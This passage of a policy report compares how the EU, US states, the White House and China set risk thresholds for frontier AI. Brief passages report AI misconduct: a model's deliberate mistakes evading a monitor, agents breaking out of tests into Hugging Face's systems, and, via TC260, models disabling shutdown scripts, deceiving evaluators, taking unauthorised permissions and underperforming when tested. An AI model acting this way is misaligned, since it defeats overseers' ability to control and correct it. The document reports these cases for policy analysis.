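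American leadership is another weak point. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) reports that Chinese state media had already described a call to slow AI development by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a disguised attempt to contain China. China may be equally suspicious of a measure designed by American companies and an American agency.

### Company influence over the yardstick

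A company that helps to define a measure can favour one on which it looks safe or successful, even if it is honest. OpenAI knows more about automated research than almost any government, so excluding it would probably make the standards worse. It says the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models. But it has an obvious interest in the result, and it supports Appia, a standards effort meant to help national and international institutions "trust each other's work".

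Companies have even more influence over the evidence. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but also that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The public version of the November report lacks most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it. McCandlish defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

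His second reason is serious, because full publication could speed up the process the threshold is meant to control. But without it, foreign governments are in a worse position than they are with cyber tests. A second institute can repeat a hacking test if it has the model, but it would need Anthropic's internal records to repeat a measurement of the company's pace. Giving several governments' institutes confidential access would be a reasonable compromise, though Anthropic would have to trust each of them not to leak.

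### Shifting resources once a threshold is crossed

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their colleagues suggest that if slowing AI becomes necessary, governments should set a threshold at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed it would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

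They aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they want preparations that impose little burden if the danger never appears, don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and don't create a regulator likely to be misused. They haven't defined "severe" numerically or chosen a unit of measurement.

OpenAI's records give some idea of how a shift might work. In the week after the company restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training it analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, enough to replace about 85% of the loss. Companies can evidently redirect computing power quickly. But without an incentive to do otherwise, OpenAI used most of the freed computing power to train and experiment with other models, so a limit on one model may do little to slow research as a whole.

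Fist and colleagues want companies to publish far more about how much of their research they automate, but they oppose requiring this by law. They would limit mandatory public disclosure to matters such as risk management and incidents. The law might then set a threshold without giving the regulator a right to the figure that shows whether a company has crossed it.

Two federal bills would provide part of the information. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on any internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The word "materially" is as open to dispute as "significantly" is in Anthropic's threshold for biological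 weapons.

### A waiting period, a new unit and the first government responses

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Outsiders could check this limit from usage records without agreeing on a unit for how much research AI does. But Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so new ones were arriving every month or two. At that pace, a wait of 60 to 90 days would often keep a model from working on its immediate successor, while a 14-day wait would only leave it less time to help.

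The programmer Jeremy Howard had asked for something much stricter in June. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that if a company wants a slowdown and has the best model, "you should ensure your org can't use it". By then, Anthropic had limited how well Claude helped users trying to build frontier language models.

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed yet another unit. It suggested a series of capability thresholds based on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, but a fair comparison requires testing the models on the same text, which none of them has seen in training. Perplexity also doesn't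 directly measure how much research a model does, and a rival's model might be worse at predicting text but better at running experiments.

The condition for passing OpenAI's first threshold is more promising because it would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model, which addresses the step at which staff lose control. But it could be hard to meet, since a monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate mistakes when OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection.

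The British government also responded that day. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four guardrails he wants countries to agree on: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. He hopes to secure this agreement through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. None of the guardrails specifies how much automated research is too much, but the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

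Britain may therefore produce a first draft of the standards that OpenAI wanted the United States to lead on. The American centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

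## The European Union: developers set the limits and the regulator reviews them

Britain and the United States are still discussing standards, but the European Union has a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks. The AI Act calls these risks "systemic", meaning that they come from the abilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act leaves developers to set their own limits on how much of this risk is acceptable, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, reviews their reasoning.

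The procedure is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Code contains ten commitments on safety and security. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can demonstrate compliance another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find a signatory in breach of the law.

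### One model through the Code

A signatory first writes a safety framework and then applies it to each model. This section illustrates the steps with an invented model and the experts' figures from the earlier cybercrime example.

The developer first identifies risks. Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The developer must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it finds, for example one in which criminal groups use the model to break into companies' networks.

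Under Commitment 3, the developer then gathers information such as records of past incidents, tests the model, builds a risk model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the estimate in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", or in percentages and euros. This developer estimates $170 million a year in added losses, based on its model's score of 54% on a set of hacking tasks and the experts' figures.

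Measure 4.1 requires tiers for each of the four named risks. The developer must define them by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. This developer puts its tiers at scores of 40%, 60% and 80%. A model below 60% needs only ordinary safeguards, one at 60% needs a filter that blocks help with attacks, and one at 80% can go only to vetted customers. Because one tier must remain unreached, a signatory that used only OpenAI's High and Critical levels would have to add a third level for cyberattacks once a model like Astra reached Critical.

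The developer must also justify its tiers by explaining how they keep each risk, and all the risks together, acceptable. In this example, it says that it tolerates $200 million a year in added losses from cybercrime, which corresponds to a score of 60%.

The developer then adds a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, tests that understated the model's ability and safeguards that users may get around. Its earlier models gained eight points after release as users built better tools, so it treats the score of 54% as 62%. This raises the estimated loss to $230 million and moves the model into the second tier.

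Measure 4.2 allows the developer to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The risk isn't acceptable, so the developer adds the filter and repeats the assessment. Tests suggest that the filter would stop 80% of the added attacks, but the developer assumes it will stop only 60% because some users will find ways round it. That leaves $92 million in expected losses, which is within the limit, so the developer releases the model.

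By the release date, the developer must give the AI Office a report with its reasons for proceeding, its safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. In this case, one condition would be a gain of more than eight points after release. The report also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 working days for the full one. The Code does not require developers to get the AI Office's approval before a model goes on sale.

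### Whose tolerance the Code applies

The developer in the example chose the $200 million limit. With a limit of $50 million, it would have needed a better filter before releasing the same model, and with a limit of $2 billion, it could have released the model with no filter. In each case it would have followed the same steps and had to justify its choice to the AI Office only afterwards.

Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, say that developers decide for themselves what risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. This is an advantage, but CSET somewhat overstates it, because developers may update their frameworks as long as they record what they changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five working days of approving it. Anthropic narrowed its CB-2 threshold two weeks before deciding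 that Mythos 5 had not crossed it. The Code might not have prevented that change, but the AI Office would have received an explanation of it.

The AI Office can reject a developer's limit, because the Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks whatever their own frameworks allow. But the Office has no official figure to compare the limit with. Neither the Act's definition of systemic risk nor Measure 4.1 gives a number of deaths, a sum of money or a probability, whereas some American state laws define catastrophe in figures. To reject the $200 million limit, the Office would have to show that the justification was weak, the margin was too small or the remaining risk wasn't "acceptable", a word the Code's glossary doesn't define.

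The drafters left the amount of tolerable harm open, although they used numbers elsewhere. When developers decide how well to protect a model from theft, they must consider outside attackers, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

The Code also sets a moving baseline for security. It does not require developers to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But it means that a company outside the EU could end other developers' security duties under the Code by releasing a strong enough model for anyone to download.

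The limit a developer chooses also applies across the whole EU market, however much countries' defences differ. The AI Office could consider these differences when it reviews the limit, but the Code doesn't require developers to make a separate estimate for each country.

US law could also limit what American developers show the AI Office. Signatories may remove material from their reports if national security laws require it, so in the most sensitive cases the AI Office might have to judge a developer's reasoning without the supporting evidence.

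### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models. By May, OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also have a model recalled. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of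 up to €600 million.

The AI Office has added 38 staff, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests, and did so before making the incidents public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set covered security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

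Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the recipients when she announced the requests to Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the two American companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to the same report, legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. The Code applies to a model's whole life, including development before release, but it is voluntary and can't widen the scope of the law.

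*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their own models.

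These questions should help the AI Office judge whether companies manage risk competently. None of the reported questions is about whether a company has set a tier too high, so it isn't yet clear how the AI Office would argue that a developer tolerates too much risk.

Virkkunen has come closer to stating a limit. In her October interview, she said a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Taken literally, this is stricter than the Code, which lets a developer sell a dangerous model if safeguards make the risk acceptable. OpenAI used that reasoning when it rated Astra as Critical and released it with restrictions.

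### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Companies' published frameworks would give the AI Office little help in reviewing the risk tolerances those companies set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues, who adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm promises.

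Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best provision from any of the twelve for each criterion would have scored 51%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting provisions that other companies already have.

The scores for defining a risk tolerance were lower still. Meta led with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none described a process for setting it. xAI gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no equivalent for loss of control. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI little credit for its severe harm figures because it attached no probability to them.

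Comparing the frameworks with established risk management also shows which gaps the Code fills:

| Established practice | The twelve frameworks | The EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| State the tolerated risk as a probability and a severity | None does | Developers estimate both but can express their limit in other ways |
| Search for risks that nobody has listed | All score 10% or less | Developers must look beyond the four named risks and run open-ended tests |
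| Appoint a senior executive for risk | Nine score 0% | A risk executive with no product or research role is part of the standard way to comply |
| Involve internal auditors | Seven score 0% | An internal audit function is part of the standard way to comply |
| Stop if safeguards are inadequate | None scores above 50% | Developers may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable |

A company that followed the Code would probably score much better on governance than most of the twelve did, but it could still leave its risk tolerance almost as vague as before.

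International standards wouldn't necessarily fix this. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, follows much the same steps as the Code, which are to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks. It also lets each organisation choose its own criteria. Nuclear and aviation companies face firmer limits because regulators set them, so adopting those industries' procedures without their regulators' limits would still let AI developers choose their own.

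There are reasons to be cautious about the rankings. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which also produced the framework behind the criteria and helped write the policy of G42, the company that came third. They scored companies' written policies, so a company could score well even if its threshold was far too high. Meta leads on risk tolerance even though its "uniquely enable" test has a moving baseline. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, before the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The finding that no company states a probability is more reliable than the rankings because readers can check it against the frameworks.

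### A common list of precursor abilities

If every company defines its own tiers, the AI Office can't easily compare them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing these tiers with a standard list of precursor abilities, the smaller skills a model would need before it could do something very dangerous. Standards bodies such as ISO or the American NIST would agree on the list, and companies would adopt it in their policies. The Frontier Model Forum could start by seeking agreement among developers.

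For cyberattacks, the list might include finding an unknown flaw, turning it into a working attack, moving from one machine to another and avoiding detection. A regulator could then see that one company's model had three of the four skills and another's had two, even if the companies named their tiers differently. Evaluators could also warn of danger earlier, because they would see the separate skills appear before a model could combine them.

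The second draft of the Code, quoted by Pistillo, asked signatories to define tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale" where possible. The final Measure 4.1 asks for measurable tiers but not comparable ones, so a developer can satisfy it with a test that no other company runs.

A common list would improve comparisons, but it wouldn't settle how many of the skills are too many. It could also miss a new route to the same harm, or give the same weight to a rare skill and a common one. Standards bodies work by consensus, which takes time, while OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in seven months. The list would probably work best as a minimum for every developer to report, with each free to add its own tests.

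### The case for letting developers choose

Samwald and colleagues had good reasons for leaving developers room to set the limits. They describe how best to make models safe as an evolving challenge, and they want developers to be able to use more efficient methods that give equal or better results. A fixed test can quickly become useless. If the EU had written a threshold score on ExploitBench into the Code in 2025, Astra's 100% would have shown that the model had crossed the threshold but not by how far. Developers also know their models better than the AI Office does.

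Flexibility can make safeguards better as well as cheaper. The Code encourages methods that reduce a particular danger while preserving useful abilities, for example by limiting help with weapons without blocking ordinary medical research. A uniform rule might have led every developer to use the same crude filter. Stelling and colleagues criticise vague promises but accept that some discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain.

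These arguments are strong for tests and safeguards, which change as models and methods improve, but much weaker for the amount of harm people will accept. A new benchmark might change the estimate of how many attacks a model would cause, but it gives the public no reason to tolerate more of them. Developers also have a financial interest in a lenient limit.

The Commission could let developers choose their tests and still publish its own limit, even a rough one, on the added harm it will accept from each kind of risk. Developers would then have to show that their tiers kept a model within that limit, and the AI Office would have a standard to judge them by. The 27 member countries would find it difficult to agree on a figure, and the first one would probably be wrong. But the AI Office already has to decide whether a developer's limit is acceptable, and without a published figure neither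 the developer nor the public can tell how it will decide.

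## The United States: harm figures in state law and voluntary federal commitments

The European Union's AI Office has no official figure for the harm it will accept, but California has a partial one. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, defines a catastrophe by a number of victims and a sum of money, but lets each developer decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. New York has since adopted the same definition, and Illinois has modelled a law on those of both states. The federal government has no comparable law and relies mainly on voluntary commitments from developers.

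### More than 50 people or $1 billion

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

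- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An official analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft of the law that put the figure at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. A later Assembly analysis gives the final figure of 50. Legislators could not have determined which number was right by testing a model. If the law's two limits mark equal harm, one death or serious injury counts the same as $20 million of damage. Under the earlier draft, it would have counted the same as $10 million.

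OpenAI's figures for severe harm, thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, are far higher than California's. A developer that based its thresholds only on figures like OpenAI's could overlook incidents that count under California law.

California's definition also leaves out much ordinary crime. In the invented example of the 1,000 criminal groups, each successful attack cost $50 million. A model that added 30 such attacks a year would cause $1.5 billion in annual losses. It would still pose no catastrophic risk under SB 53, because no single attack comes near $1 billion and criminals direct each one.

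The law also sets a baseline by excluding information from a model if the public can find it in substantially similar form in a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). So a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same information, as it could under Meta's "uniquely enable" test. The baseline can still rise, since anyone can post a model's answers on a website, but it doesn't rise automatically with each release. The exclusion covers only information, so there is no baseline for what a model does by itself, such as hacking.

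### Two developers and the same catastrophe

Suppose developers A and B each have a model that could help someone carry out an attack that kills 60 people. A will release its model if the yearly probability of the attack is no more than 1%, and B if it is no more than 0.01%. Developer C is worried about a smaller attack, which would kill 40 people and seriously injure nobody else, and accepts a probability of 10%.

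| Developer | Deaths in one attack | Accepted yearly probability | Expected deaths per year | Large enough to count in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1% | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | 60 | 0.01% | 0.006 | Yes |
| C | 40 | 10% | 4 | No |

A tolerates a hundred times as much risk as B. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack would be about 9.6% at A's limit and 0.1% at B's. Yet both could publish their thresholds, follow them and comply with SB 53. C accepts more expected deaths than A and B combined, but its attack is too small to meet the law's definition.

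The only limit on probability is the phrase "foreseeable and material", which the legislators didn't define. B might argue that a 0.01% risk isn't material, and a court would have to decide. An earlier version of New York's law came closer to setting a probability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Read literally, that would have excluded all three developers. New York later replaced this wording with California's definition.

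A state has a decent reason to leave the probability out, since it would struggle to enforce it. A has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an attack and B has a 99.9% chance, so a regulator couldn't tell from a clean record which had been more careful. But a state could require developers to publish the probability they accept without setting a maximum. This would be a small burden for them and would at least make the difference between A and B public. New York could probably do this without a new law, because its regulator may consider additional publication requirements that help with safety and transparency.

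### What developers must publish

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. "Large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. Smaller developers are exempt from these heavier duties even if their models are dangerous.

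A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Before or at release, the developer must also summarise its assessment of those risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state sets no threshold itself, but a developer that violates its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

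This makes a voluntary threshold enforceable at whatever level the company chose. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. If one company writes that it "will" stop at a certain score and another writes that it "may consider" stopping, only the first can easily break its promise.

Developers can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A company could therefore release a model before explaining its new threshold. The EU's Code allows much less time for notifying the AI Office.

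The $1 million penalty is small for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about 26 minutes, whereas the EU can fine it 3% of its turnover. Repeated violations cost more, and the bad publicity might matter more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026. The amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026) has the same harm figures, compute limit and revenue test as California's law. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to supervise developers, who must fund the office.

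Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| Duty of large developers | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
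| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Regularly |
| Have an independent audit | No | No | Every year, from January 2028 |

The Illinois start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the incident deadline comes from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

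### Who checks the developers

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, but not until 2030, to give the few existing AI auditors time to grow into an industry. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026) reports that Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted audit report, send a copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and keep the unredacted version for as long as the model is in use plus five years. Such an audit could catch a lapse like Anthropic's missing filters on contractors' conversations, but it is less useful for judging the risk limit a developer sets. An auditor could confirm that developer A followed its framework perfectly without considering whether its 1% limit was too high.

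In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), a group of thirteen led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, study how California should put its law into practice. They describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify what they claim. They think California will need to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also think the level of detail in company frameworks is one of the choices that will shape the law for years. Two of the thirteen have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, one to Anthropic and the other to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

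They are right to worry about incidents, because SB 53 defines them narrowly. Developers have to report:

- theft of a model or tampering with it, if someone dies or suffers injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control that kills or injures someone;
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

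OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without any reported deaths or injuries. A similar incident would be reportable only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage or if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes. The state could therefore fail to learn of the kind of near miss that Koessler and colleagues wanted collected.

### When a federal rule can replace a state rule

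In law firm commentaries, Levi and colleagues call the state laws part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard because developers will operate in all three states. Both descriptions fit, since a company can write one framework that satisfies all three states, but a report to California doesn't count as a report to New York, or the reverse.

Both states do have a procedure for accepting federal rules in place of their own. In California it works as follows:

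1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal requirements for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the document must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal rule instead.
3. California treats the developer as compliant as long as it follows that rule. If the developer fails to, it has broken California law too.
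4. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the test.

Trade lawyers would call this equivalence, because California accepts a different rule that gives the protection it wants. The equivalence covers only incident reporting, so a developer can't use it to avoid publishing a framework, assessing a model before release or sending in summaries of risk from internal use. A federal official's judgement that a model was safe would not bind California.

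New York's version has the same test and the same narrow scope, but the two states could still reach different decisions. If a federal rule gave companies ten days to report an incident, it would be stricter than California's 15-day limit, so California could accept it if the rest of the rule was adequate. New York probably couldn't, because its limit is 72 hours. Only New York would also require the developer to send it copies of the federal reports at the same time, so California might receive less information about an incident after recognising the federal rule than before.

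A federal "guidance document" can qualify even if it's voluntary. If a developer chose to follow it and then didn't, California could penalise the developer, so the state could enforce guidance that the federal government doesn't.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, which determine which companies the law covers. The department must follow federal definitions where they fit the law's purpose. This review doesn't include the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so the state has no similar schedule for reconsidering how much harm counts.

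### The White House accord

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets officials vet advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers can choose whether to take part. That same month, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it did not publish a threshold for when it would use such compulsory powers.

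The second voluntary arrangement followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. He posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* shows that both names refer to the same agreement.

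The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
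3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, companies must monitor their models' abilities, but it sets no harm figure, probability or test score, and no level of ability at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends, so Developers A and B could both pass.

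The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to an unconfirmed report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind formed their own standards body. The accord doesn't create one, however, and OpenAI's proposal for international standards is separate.

### Whether promises are enough

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He thought several layers of audits should give people more confidence in each company's technology. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono also considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

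The best argument for the accord is speed. Companies can hire auditors now, whereas the Illinois audits don't start until 2028. Companies can also revise the two-page agreement as soon as their models change. Because the leading American developers signed together, paying for audits doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. The companies also committed to the four layers whether or not Congress requires them.

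But the agreement has no penalty for companies that ignore it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the agreement's message as "police yourselves". Three signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) had recently disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests, which suggests that internal controls alone hadn't been enough.

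Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the June order but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and that the government must be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk to national security (quoted in CGTN, 2026). His objection also applies to the accord and to SB 53, under which California can penalise a developer but cannot stop a release.

Voluntary promises probably work well for measures that companies already want, such as audits that reassure customers. They are much weaker when keeping a promise would mean giving up a lead, as Anthropic acknowledged when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. State law can make some of these promises enforceable. If a signatory wrote the four layers into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could penalise it for not following them, at least until the company changed the framework.

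### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would replace much of this arrangement with national rules. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

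Under existing state laws, California and New York each decide whether a federal reporting rule is good enough, and can withdraw their acceptance. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill would instead "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors. Developers would benefit from a single set of rules, and a foreign government would have one American system to assess instead of several. But states might no longer be able to set stricter limits. And if Congress copied the states' definition of catastrophe, each developer would still decide what probability of catastrophe to accept.

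In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Jay Obernolte, its main sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, found support in both parties for safety rules on frontier models, but considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain because of divided government. Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote on 1 December, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), that it was still unclear what form Congress's work on AI would take. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

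## China: national guidance, laboratory red lines and talks with the United States

China's main policy document on the risks of advanced AI, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is voluntary, like the White House accord. It came out on 14 September, two weeks before the accord. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted it under the guidance of China's internet regulator. Companies also contribute to these documents, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found Alibaba and Huawei among the organisations acknowledged in the previous version.

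### Self-improvement, deception and escape

Most of the framework is about ordinary problems such as invented answers, biased training data and robots that injure people. But TC260 also describes three dangers that American developers test for.

The first is self-improvement. TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of this progress escape human foresight and control. The preface gives no measure of how much automated research would be too much.

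TC260 classes deception as a risk of models themselves. It warns that a model trying to finish a task may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that detected they were being tested and deliberately underperformed.

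TC260 also cites models that escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores. It names no company, but the description fits the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems in July. TC260 says such attacks happen because developers give an agent network access and the ability to run programs, while isolation and monitoring are too weak to stop it when its reasoning goes wrong.

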